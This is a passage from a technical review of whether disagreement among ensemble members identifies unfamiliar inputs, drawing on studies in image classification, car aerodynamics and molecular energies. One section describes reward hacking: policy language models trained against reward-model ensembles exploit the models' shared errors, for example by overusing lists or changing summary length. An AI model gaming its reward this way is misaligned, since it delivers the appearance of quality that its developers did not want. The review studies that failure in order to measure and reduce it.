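Disagreement can shrink without becoming a worse signal. In the experiment with digits, the gap in mutual information between familiar and unfamiliar images shrank as the networks got wider, but the AUROC could still improve slightly because it depends only on the ranking. A fixed threshold does become unreliable, because a cut-off tuned on small networks could accept almost everything from an ensemble of large ones.

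### Inputs chosen for their high scores

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when a system searches for inputs that every ensemble member scores highly than when the inputs don't depend on the members' predictions. This kind of search happens when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then optimise another language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's weights to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original policy.

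A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation makes both kinds of response more common. Past some point, scores often keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence because a response that one model overrates should score lower on the others.

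To see how far that defence reaches, write the score from member m as

scoreₘ = quality + shared error + own errorₘ.

Let each part vary independently between responses, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and choose the best of 100 responses. On average, the chosen response has these values:

| Chosen by | Quality | Shared error | Own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
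| Average of five | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.34 |

The ensemble chooses better responses because averaging removes most of the members' individual errors. But the shared error in the chosen response also increases, because it now accounts for more of the variation in the average score. Disagreement doesn't reveal this increase, since the shared error raises all five scores equally and so doesn't affect their variance. In this model, the scores for the chosen response are no further apart than those for an ordinary one. If one member had chosen the response alone, its own error would have made its score stand out from the other four, but this contrast disappears when all five take part in choosing.

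Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got encouraging results in practice. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges to label pairs of responses. They then trained five smaller reward models on those labels, varying only the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

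They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, overoptimisation did not occur with the last two rules, but it did occur with the mean when there was label noise. The ensembles improved the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it.

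In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for leaving the original policy removed it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered. Using the disagreement between members contributed to the ensemble's advantage. When the policy optimised the mean score under label noise, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the members differed. When the rule penalised variance, the variance grew by only about 20%.

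Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But on the two tasks with human preference data, two models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to score each other's mistaken choices highly. On one summarisation task, a judge model preferred the best-of-n output to the original policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining,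 and 90% with an ensemble that did not. A common pretrained base is therefore one source of shared error. Pretraining the models separately removes part of that error, but it is very expensive.

Reward models in an ensemble shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's responses did. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for general quality, and they became shorter and lost numerical detail when it was trained for factual accuracy. In each case, all the reward models scored the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy had begun to produce outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

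The two papers agree that ensembles help but differ on how much error remains. The type of ensemble cannot explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used the less varied type and got the better result. A more likely reason is the standard used to judge responses. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to define quality, so if it had learned a human annotator's preference for long answers, longer answers would have counted as actually better. Their label noise was also random and favoured no particular kind of response. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain a slight but consistent bias that every ensemble member learns and optimisation then exaggerates. They also trained their policies roughly to convergence, which gave shared errors more time to appear.

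The study's judge had a similar weakness because it was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Switching to a language model that had never seen those data revealed more reward hacking. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can share the errors it is supposed to detect.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation such ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three separate output layers and finds that it performs about as well as three full reward models. The test again used a gold model, so it could not reveal errors from human labels. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members differ in small sets of weights added throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in the output layer. This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues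 found, because members that share less of a network can differ more in their mistakes.

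## How well does disagreement identify unfamiliar inputs in experiments?

Experimental results are mixed. In image classification, disagreement usually identifies unfamiliar inputs less well than simpler scores, some of which need only one network. When the networks predict a quantity, disagreement sometimes does better than other methods, although the spread of the predictions still tends to be too small relative to their errors. Much of the evidence that made ensembles popular is about the averaged prediction, which tends to be more accurate and less overconfident than a single network's. Getting that benefit doesn't require measuring how much the members disagree.

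### Early tests with unseen classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on pictures of letters. No digit is a correct answer for a letter, so they wanted the ensemble to spread its probability almost evenly over the ten digits. They compared it with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which takes less computation. MC dropout runs one trained network several times, switches off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the outputs as predictions from separate members. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose much faster with added members than MC dropout's did with extra runs, and MC dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The result was similar when networks trained on house numbers were tested on photographs of animals and vehicles. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks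 trained only on the dogs also became more uncertain about the other categories as the ensemble grew.

They also mixed digits with letters and accepted only predictions above a chosen confidence, as a system with a reject option would. Even among very confident predictions, accuracy was low with MC dropout but much higher with the ensemble.

The score in all these tests was either the entropy or the highest class probability of the averaged prediction. This total entropy combines the members' own uncertainty with their disagreement. Adding members doesn't systematically change their average entropy, so the rise in total entropy with ensemble size must come from disagreement. But the results are histograms of total entropy, so they don't show whether disagreement alone would have separated letters from digits better than one network's entropy.

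Lakshminarayanan and colleagues examined disagreement itself only informally. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a handwritten 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. The letter I is out of distribution but lies in a region that contains training data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared methods under data shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) cites that comparison as evidence that ensembles are less overconfident than other methods on shifted data and keep their accuracy and calibration better. Overconfidence, accuracy and calibration are also properties of the averaged prediction.

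### Two hundred ImageNet classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested disagreement on its own as a score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. They noted that earlier demonstrations of its value tended to use low-dimensional toy data. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, changing only the random seed, and assembled nine sets of OOD images. These ranged from objects similar to the training classes to colonoscopy video frames, microscope images of cancer tissue, and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine sets.

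| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 5 | 88.1% | 57.5% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6% | 47.7% |
| Average of the members' energies | 5 | 90.2% | 43.4% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth as much compute to train and run. An AUROC of 83.5% is far above chance, so disagreement did help identify unfamiliar images. The gap between the two measures is much wider on FPR@95, which depends on a single strict threshold. On iNaturalist photographs of living species, mutual information had an FPR@95 of 90%, compared with 59% for a single network's entropy.

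No score did well on classes that resembled the training classes, where FPR@95 ranged from 80% to 84%. The scores differed mainly on images that were easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

Energy, the best score in the comparison, uses the logits directly:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ),

where vₖ is the logit of class k. It is low when at least one logit is large, which is typical of familiar images. Softmax discards this information because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a two-class network with logits of 2 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 88%, and so does one with logits of 12 and 10, but the energies are −2.1 and −12.1. An image that activates neither class strongly therefore gets a higher energy even if the network appears just as confident.

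Energy can also fail far from the training data. In directions where a ReLU classifier's largest logit grows without limit, the energy falls without limit, so a sufficiently extreme input would be scored as more familiar than any training image. The experiment does not test this because all nine sets consist of valid images with bounded pixel values.

### Why uncertain members hardly disagree

Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident of different answers. On most of the unfamiliar photographs, each network was unsure and spread its probability over many classes, so the networks could not disagree much. Xia and Bouganis say that mutual information, which measures disagreement, fails because average entropy, which measures the networks' own uncertainty, works well.

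Suppose one photograph shows a familiar dog that could belong to either of two breeds. Three ensemble members assign all their probability to one breed and two assign all of theirs to the other, so the mutual information is 0.97 bits and the average entropy is zero. A second photograph shows a plant that belongs to none of the 200 classes, and every member spreads its probability evenly over the same 32 classes. For this photograph, the mutual information is zero and the average entropy is 5 bits. Ranking the images by average entropy correctly identifies the plant as less familiar, but ranking them by mutual information reverses the order.

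The number of members also limits mutual information. With five members it cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, while the average entropy can reach 7.6 bits with 200 classes. In the experiment, mutual information varied much less than average entropy. Their sum, the entropy of the averaged prediction, therefore mostly followed the average entropy, and those two scores performed almost equally well.

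Disagreement could still be useful if it provided information that average entropy doesn't. To check, Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy, using three of the OOD sets. On two of them, mutual information had nearly the same distribution for both kinds of image, and including it made detection slightly worse. On the third, photographs of textures, mutual information was slightly higher for the unfamiliar images, and including it improved detection.

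Mutual information performed best on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images make the individual members more confident, so that they can disagree strongly. They cite a similar finding from machine translation, where measures of disagreement detected a failure in which models sometimes copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it and are far too confident in the result.

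Disagreement is most promising as a check on confident mistakes, which the entropy of a single network's predictions cannot reveal. But it works only if the ensemble members make different mistakes, and members that are certain far from the training data often choose the same class.

### Why ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better anyway

Averaging scores across the five networks did improve detection, lowering the FPR@95 of entropy from 62.1% to 57.5% and that of energy from 47.7% to 43.4%. In Xia and Bouganis's explanation, which doesn't involve disagreement as a warning, each network's entropy or energy is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar images, and averaging cancels some of the errors because they differ between networks. Ensembles classify familiar images more accurately for the same reason, and here the classification error fell from 19.0% to 16.3%.

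They support the explanation with an inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log loss of the averaged probability can never exceed the average of the detectors' log losses. For example, suppose two detectors give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being unfamiliar. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The inequality compares the ensemble only with its average member, and only in log loss, so it doesn't imply that FPR@95 must fall.

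Averaging also improved results less than choosing a better score did. A single network scored by energy had an FPR@95 of 47.7%, compared with 57.5% for five networks scored by average entropy. An engineer who has the compute for five networks should therefore first consider which score to use.

### Does disagreement rise for its own sake?

The unfamiliar images in that experiment belonged to classes the networks had never seen. Abe and colleagues ran a similar check using different photographs of the classes in the training data, with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Some test sets were attempts to repeat the original collection process, one took its images from a different source, and others contained images altered with effects such as blur or fog.

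They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σₖ p(k)², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For this measure,

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + disagreement,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. When five certain members split three to two, for example, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.48, all of it due to disagreement.

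Abe and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, the expected disagreement was almost the same for shifted and familiar images. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or were not statistically significant. Disagreement rose because the shifted sets contained more images that every member was unsure about, so a score based only on the members' own uncertainty would have captured nearly all of the change.

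This is a problem for the standard reading of disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If disagreement measured a lack of relevant training data, it should be higher on shifted images even when the members' own uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference does behave this way on a problem simple enough to compute. The failure therefore comes from how imperfectly deep ensembles approximate a posterior, and choosing the members better might avoid it. Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate sources of uncertainty.

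The distribution shifts were moderate, since every test image belonged to a class with many training examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about regions with no training data, where the case for using disagreement should be strongest.

### One larger network instead of several

The same paper includes the comparison between ensembles and wider single networks that Dern and colleagues cited. The comparison used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is lower for better predictions. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers and one wider network both scored about 0.084 on familiar CIFAR-10 images and about 0.210 on a newly collected set.

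Relative to a single ResNet-18, the two systems' gains on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones. This matters for interpreting disagreement because of an identity like Krogh and Vedelsby's:

average member Brier score − ensemble Brier score = disagreement.

Disagreement on an image equals the improvement from averaging the ensemble members' predictions for it. A larger network improves on much the same images, so disagreement also roughly predicts where a larger network would do better. An image can have low disagreement and a large error if a larger network would also get it wrong.

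In a broader comparison, Abe and colleagues plotted performance on shifted images against performance on familiar ones for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as single networks. They did better on shifted images than their own members, but only about as well as single networks that were equally accurate on familiar images, such as an ensemble and a single network that both had 95% accuracy.

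Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and they acknowledge that training one model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. But they warn against trusting disagreement as a measure of uncertainty when no labels are available to check it.

### Estimating an error rate without labels

A system's operator may want to know how often its predictions are wrong on new data without labeling any. Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating this by training two networks separately and counting how often they give different answers. They found that this disagreement rate was often close to the networks' average error rate, and proved that the two rates are equal when the ensemble is calibrated for every class.

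The reasoning resembles Freund and colleagues' analysis of random members of the version space. Suppose 80% of the members classify a certain type of image as a cat and 20% as a dog. Two random members then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 80% of such images show cats and the rest dogs, a random member is also wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). If only 60% show cats, the members still disagree 32% of the time, but a random member is wrong 44% of the time.

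Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using disagreement to estimate error is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels for the new data. An operator who has those labels can measure the error directly.

One could avoid the circularity by assuming that calibration on familiar data carries over to unfamiliar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds photographs from ImageNet. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet and on PACS, another benchmark for distribution shift. The proof therefore offers the least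 assurance on unfamiliar images with high disagreement, where an operator would especially want an estimate.

Yet the estimate worked better than the proof would suggest. Across groups of images, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off. An operator could therefore use the disagreement rate to decide which groups to check first, without trusting it as an error rate. Kirsch and Gal regard this relationship as real but unexplained.

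The disagreement rate in these studies is cruder than mutual information because it measures total uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal show that the same theory applies to two answers drawn at random from a single network's predicted probabilities, so the success of the disagreement rate is only partial evidence that comparing separate models is useful. They also report a result by Garg and colleagues (2022), who set an entropy threshold so that the share of predictions it rejected on familiar data matched the known error rate. On shifted data, the share rejected by this threshold estimated the error rate better than disagreement did, but both estimates became less accurate as the shift increased.

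### Predicting quantities

A network that outputs a single number can't express doubt by spreading probability over several answers, so the problem Xia and Bouganis found, where members that are each uncertain can't also disagree, does not arise in the same form. These networks also have no softmax to hide differences between ensemble members. Disagreement should therefore work better for them, and the evidence partly supports this.

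Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021) built test problems for which they knew the right amount of uncertainty. The true function was a sum of known shapes with unknown coefficients, such as four sine waves of different frequencies. They could therefore compare each neural method with a reference method that was given the shapes and estimated only the coefficients. They used ensembles of 120 networks, far more than usual, so chance variation in the measured spread was small.

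In the sine-wave problem, the networks trained on 50 noisy examples with inputs between −4 and 4 and made predictions for inputs between −6 and 6. Schmähling and colleagues repeated the training 50 times with new noise. They counted how often the true value fell within 1.96 standard deviations of the average prediction, which should happen 95% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. The reference method achieved this rate everywhere, inside and outside the training range.

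Inside the range, ensembles that used bagging or added adversarial examples (training inputs altered slightly to increase a network's error) covered the true value about 95% of the time or more. Several versions of dropout fell well short of that, especially as the function grew more complicated. At an input of −5.11, just over one unit outside the range, the ensembles were again the only neural methods whose spread was large enough. Disagreement clearly succeeded here in a region without training data, although the input was still close to the range.

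Schmähling and colleagues did not see the same success with a second function, a polynomial with an adjustable number of inputs. They again trained the networks on values between −4 and 4. At a test point where every input was about −4.26, barely outside the range, all the neural methods usually missed the true value. In a third problem with two inputs, the bagged ensemble's coverage was also well below 95% outside the training range, but not inside it. The spread usually grew outside the range, but often by too little.

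The reference method succeeded at the same points because it was built on the correct assumption that the function was made of sine waves, which allowed it to extrapolate. Training more networks of the same kind does not add that assumption. Even 120 members failed to cover the true function, which suggests that ensemble size was not the main problem.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found a related weakness when they trained networks on 20 noisy samples of x³. The spread of predictions from five networks trained only to minimise squared error measured uncertainty less well than a variance that the networks learned to predict along with each value. Combining several networks that predicted a variance improved the estimates further, especially away from the training data. Later studies in science and engineering often compare the members' disagreement with their predicted variance to see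 which better indicates uncertainty.

### Aerodynamics of unfamiliar cars

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested ensembles on a problem of realistic size. In computer-aided engineering (CAE), a surrogate is a network that imitates a slow physical simulation. Theirs predicted the air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface. If engineers knew which predictions to distrust, they could run the full simulation only for those designs.

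The networks trained on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail. The researchers then tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a distinct boot, and 100 estatebacks, whose roof extends to a steep rear end. They considered the notchback the smaller change in shape. All three methods used the same network design:

- a deep ensemble of five members;
- MC dropout with 20 runs of one network, which learned how often to switch off its units;
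- one network with a Gaussian process as its output layer, whose variance depends on the distance to training examples in the network's feature space, plus a learned estimate of the remaining error.

Each car's score was the predicted standard deviation averaged over its surface. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the unfamiliar body style from new fastbacks.

| Method | Notchback | Estateback |
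|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 56% | 88% |
| MC dropout | 45% | 65% |
| Gaussian process, total variance | 51% | 72% |

Disagreement was clearly the best detector of estatebacks. No method detected notchbacks reliably better than chance, and the ensemble's 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 48% to 64%. Missing the notchbacks mattered little, because the ensemble's pressure error was only 4% higher on them than on fastbacks, compared with 35% higher on estatebacks. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it measures how well a score recognises unfamiliar designs, even when the predictions for them are nearly as good as usual.

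The ensemble's spread rose by only 11% on estatebacks, about a third as much as the error. That was enough to identify them as unusual but not to show how much less accurate the predictions were. The spread also rose less than the error with the other two methods, as it did when Tangsali and colleagues tested those methods on airfoils at steeper or shallower angles than in training. Networks that extrapolate in nearly straight lines would show the same pattern.

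The ensemble's spread was much too small even on familiar fastbacks. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations around the ensemble's prediction covered the true value at only 68% of points, instead of the target 95%. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the standard deviations by constants between 2.6 and 3.4, chosen using 100 separate fastbacks. Coverage rose to 95% on new fastbacks and stayed at 95% on both unfamiliar body styles, where the other methods' coverage fell to between 91% and 93%.

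That result can be compatible with the slow growth of the spread, because the growth figures are for pressure alone, whereas coverage is averaged over pressure and three components of friction. Coverage also depends only on how many points fall outside the interval, not how far outside they are, so a few much larger errors hardly affect it.

The ensemble was less useful for finding errors within one car. Across the car's surface, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was about 0.55 for the ensemble, similar to MC dropout's, but above 0.7 for the Gaussian process. Most of the Gaussian process's total variance came from its learned estimate of the remaining error, not from distance to the training data. Training a model to predict its errors thus located them better than measuring differences between networks, much as it had with Sun and colleagues' classifier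 in traffic.

Engineers often care more about a car's drag, its total air resistance, than about the pressure at each point. None of the methods consistently assigned higher uncertainty to cars with larger drag errors. Tangsali and colleagues point out that if the drag predictions share a bias, it causes the same error for many cars, and a score that varies from car to car can't rank that error. When they used average uncertainty to choose which cars to send back to the simulator, the remaining predictions were only modestly more accurate.

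Five networks also give a noisy measurement of spread. Under ideal conditions, the measurement from 20 MC dropout runs would be less than half as noisy. The ensemble still recognised estatebacks best, perhaps partly because averaging over the whole surface removed some of the noise. That averaging would not help an engineer who needs to know whether the prediction at one point is reliable.

### Energies of unfamiliar molecules

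*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, by Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), examines ensembles of ten networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Each network also predicted a variance, so the researchers could compare two signs of low confidence, the disagreement between the networks and the average of their predicted variances.

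Tolloso and colleagues trained one group of ensembles from scratch on 5,000 accurate but computationally demanding quantum calculations. They trained another group on 50,000 less demanding calculations, then fine-tuned it on the accurate ones. They repeated the procedure on five splits of the data. One test held out 40% of the molecular systems. Another used familiar systems with their atoms in higher-energy arrangements. In that test, the networks trained on the lower half of each system's energies and made predictions for roughly the top 45%.

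The researchers tested separately whether each uncertainty estimate ranked the predictions by error and whether its size matched the errors. To test the ranking, they discarded the most uncertain predictions step by step and compared the remaining error with what remained when they discarded the predictions with the largest errors first.

In the ensembles trained from scratch, disagreement ranked errors worse than either the predicted variance or the sum of the two on every test set. After pretraining on the less compute-intensive calculations, it ranked errors at least as well as the predicted variance on three of the four test sets. Pretraining also made the predictions more accurate. The ensembles in both groups had the same number of members and the same architecture, so an engineer could not have predicted the improvement in ranking from either.

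The ensembles ranked their errors by size better on unfamiliar molecules than on familiar ones, and calibration hardly changed. Ranking also improved on higher-energy arrangements, and Tolloso and colleagues suggest that this was because the errors were larger. However, the ensembles severely underestimated those errors. The calibration error of the total variance rose about fourfold for ensembles trained from scratch and sevenfold for pretrained ones, and recalibrating the variance on familiar data did not solve the problem.

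Much of this overconfidence in the pretrained ensembles came from the predicted variance. As the ensembles adjusted to the accurate calculations, their predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on unfamiliar data, while the calibration of disagreement stayed comparatively stable. The variance may have fallen because each network made small errors on the training examples and so learned to predict small errors. Disagreement has an advantage here because no network learns it directly from those errors.

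The ranking also helped in choosing new training data. From a pool of 2,500 high-energy arrangements, the researchers selected 500 to add, either at random or by predicted uncertainty. Choosing by uncertainty helped the pretrained ensembles more than those trained from scratch, even though the pretrained ones were already more accurate.

The high-energy test inputs were still fairly close to the training data. From the 5,000 arrangements in each split, Tolloso and colleagues excluded 13 to 16 in which atoms were closer together than in any training example. These were the clearest cases of inputs in a region with no training data, and because they were excluded, the favourable ranking results do not apply to them.

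### Results by task and distance

The table lists the main comparisons. "Distance" describes how the test inputs differed from the training data, because no single unit applies to photographs, cars and molecules.

| Task and number of members | Distance | Rival | Outcome for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes, 5 | Unseen classes, from similar objects to noise | Entropy of one network | Worse, with an FPR@95 of 79% against 62% |
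| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 5 | Familiar classes in new or altered photographs | Members' own uncertainty | Adds almost no information |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | Familiar classes, partly from another collection | Error rate measured with labels | Rises with the error rate, but calibration gets worse |
| Sums of sine waves, 120 | About 1 unit outside a training range of 8 | Several kinds of dropout | Better, with a large enough spread at the tested point |
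| Polynomials, 120 | About 0.3 units outside the range in each input | Several kinds of dropout | Spread too small, as with the rivals |
| Car aerodynamics, 5 | Notchbacks, after training on fastbacks | Gaussian process, MC dropout | Close to chance, as with the rivals |
| Car aerodynamics, 5 | Estatebacks, after training on fastbacks | Gaussian process, MC dropout | Better, with an AUROC of 88% against 72% and 65% |
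| Molecular energies, 10 | Unseen molecules or higher-energy arrangements | Members' predicted variance | Worse ranking when trained from scratch, often as good or better after pretraining |

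## Can models be trained to disagree where there is no data?

Models can be trained to disagree where there is no data, but someone must decide in advance how much they should disagree, or on which inputs. In an ordinary deep ensemble, disagreement far from the data is a by-product of random starting weights. Some newer methods create disagreement deliberately, by adding randomness that training cannot remove or by rewarding ensemble members for differing. Others search for a model that fits the training data but disagrees with the classifier in use.

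### Randomness that training cannot remove

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) build each ensemble member by adding the outputs of a trainable network and a second network, called the prior function, whose random weights stay fixed. For each member, they perturb the training data slightly, for example by resampling it, draw a random prior function, and train the other network until the sum fits the data. The trainable network compensates for the prior function near the training examples, so the members agree there, but nothing forces it to do so elsewhere, so the members can disagree.

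The courier company's linear model shows the effect. With a fixed random weight u added to each trainable weight w, a member predicts

(w₁ + u₁) × distance + (w₂ + u₂) × snow.

Weight decay still shrinks w₂ to zero in every member, which removed all disagreement about snow in the original model. But weight decay does not act on the fixed weight u₂. If the members' values of u₂ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of b, their predictions for 10 centimetres of snow have a standard deviation of 10b minutes.

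The company has to choose b, like the scale of the starting weights, without any data on snow. With b = 5 the spread would be 50 minutes, which happens to equal the true delay, but the models would fit the summer deliveries equally well with any other b.

With this linear prior function, the members still agree closely when a familiar feature takes an extreme value, as in a 1,000-kilometre delivery in July, because the data determine the sum w₁ + u₁. A nonlinear prior function could make them disagree about such a delivery, by an amount that depends on the shapes of the random functions.

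For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of the procedure draws ensemble members from the exact Bayesian posterior. This version requires label noise of the right size and a matching penalty on the trainable weights. If b is poorly chosen, the posterior will still be poor.

They also show why resampling is not enough. They fitted small ReLU networks to 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with a label of zero everywhere except at the right-hand end. An ordinary ensemble's predictions had almost no spread anywhere. Resampling produced a wide spread to the right of the data but almost none to the left, because every resample has only zeros at the left-hand end.

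Their aim was exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. At the start of each attempt, the agent picks one ensemble member at random and takes the actions for which that member predicts the most reward. If the members disagree about an unvisited place, some of them probably predict high reward there, and the agent tends to go there when it picks one of those members. Without prior functions, the ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere if the agent has never received one.

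In one test, the agent moves through an N × N grid, where only one of 2^N strategies earns the reward and each correct step carries a small penalty. Random exploration would need about 2^N attempts. With prior functions, the number of attempts the ensemble needed grew roughly as N³ in grids of up to 60 × 60, while ensembles without them failed on the larger grids. For N = 60, N³ is 216,000 and 2^N is about 10¹⁸. In a harder version of a standard pole-balancing task, only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward.

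Osband and colleagues chose the scale of the prior functions by trying several values. When it was too small in the pole task, the agent ended up staying still, and when it was too large, learning took longer. They could compare scales by how much reward the agent earned on each attempt. An operator who has no labels from a region cannot tune the scale there in this way. Unnecessary disagreement also does little harm in exploration, because it only leads to a wasted visit. These experiments are strong evidence that added disagreement helps an agent gather data, but they do not test whether the disagreement matches the size of the errors.

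### Pushing members apart

In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) add a repulsive force between ensemble members. At every training step, each network moves towards a better fit and away from the other networks. The force fades at long distances. They prove that suitable versions of the force produce samples from the exact posterior when the ensemble has infinitely many members.

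They tried measuring distance between the networks' weights, but very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. They therefore also tried measuring distance between predictions. They couldn't compare two networks on every possible input, so they used batches of training inputs. But the members also have to fit the labels on those inputs. The method can produce disagreement in regions without training data only indirectly, if functions that differ slightly on the training data differ more elsewhere.

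This worked in a toy regression with two clusters of training points. In the gap between the clusters, predictions spread too little in ordinary ensembles and in those with repelled weights, while repelling the predictions themselves gave nearly the spread of a much more exact Bayesian method. The results with images were mixed. The table compares an ordinary ensemble with one of the versions that repel predictions, using the AUROC of two scores for detecting unfamiliar images.

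| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Score | Ordinary ensemble | Repelled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | Entropy | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | Disagreement | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Entropy | 84.3% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Disagreement | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Repulsion made disagreement slightly more useful in both tests. On CIFAR-10, however, it lowered the AUROC of entropy by five points and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy was still the best score. In the clothing test, an ensemble without repulsion, whose members used different training settings, reached 98.1% on disagreement.

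### Rewarding disagreement on random inputs

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, reward disagreement outside the training data directly. They were concerned that small ensembles can agree far from the data by chance, which they call uncertainty collapse. Their method minimises

average error on training data − γ × average variance on random inputs,

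where γ sets the strength of the reward. Each training step uses a batch of training examples and an equally large batch of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

The networks in their regression experiments have bounded outputs because the members could otherwise increase the variance without limit. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the variance of four members is at most 1, with two members at each extreme. The spread in a region without data therefore depends heavily on γ and the permitted range, and neither is evidence about the true answer there.

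Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not worsen predictions on held-out familiar data. In a one-dimensional example with four networks, γ = 3 gave a wide spread in the empty regions and a narrow one near the data. With γ = 10 the spread was wide everywhere, although the average prediction stayed accurate near the data. Without the reward, even 120 networks had too little spread in one of the empty regions.

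They also trained ensembles to predict how strongly 38 proteins bind to short DNA sequences, using 300 training sequences for each protein. They tested the ensembles on the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly, which they had excluded from training. The reward lowered the average log loss from 0.749 to 0.715 and improved predictions for 26 of the 38 proteins. On another excluded set, which contained sequences made up mostly of the bases G and C, it improved predictions for only 20 of the 38.

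This problem has only about 32,000 possible sequences, so random sampling can cover the input space well. That becomes impossible with many features. Suppose a region spans half the range of every feature. With two features, a quarter of uniformly drawn inputs fall in it, but with 20 features only about one in a million do. A uniformly random image looks like static, so ensemble members that learn to disagree on such images may still agree on a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

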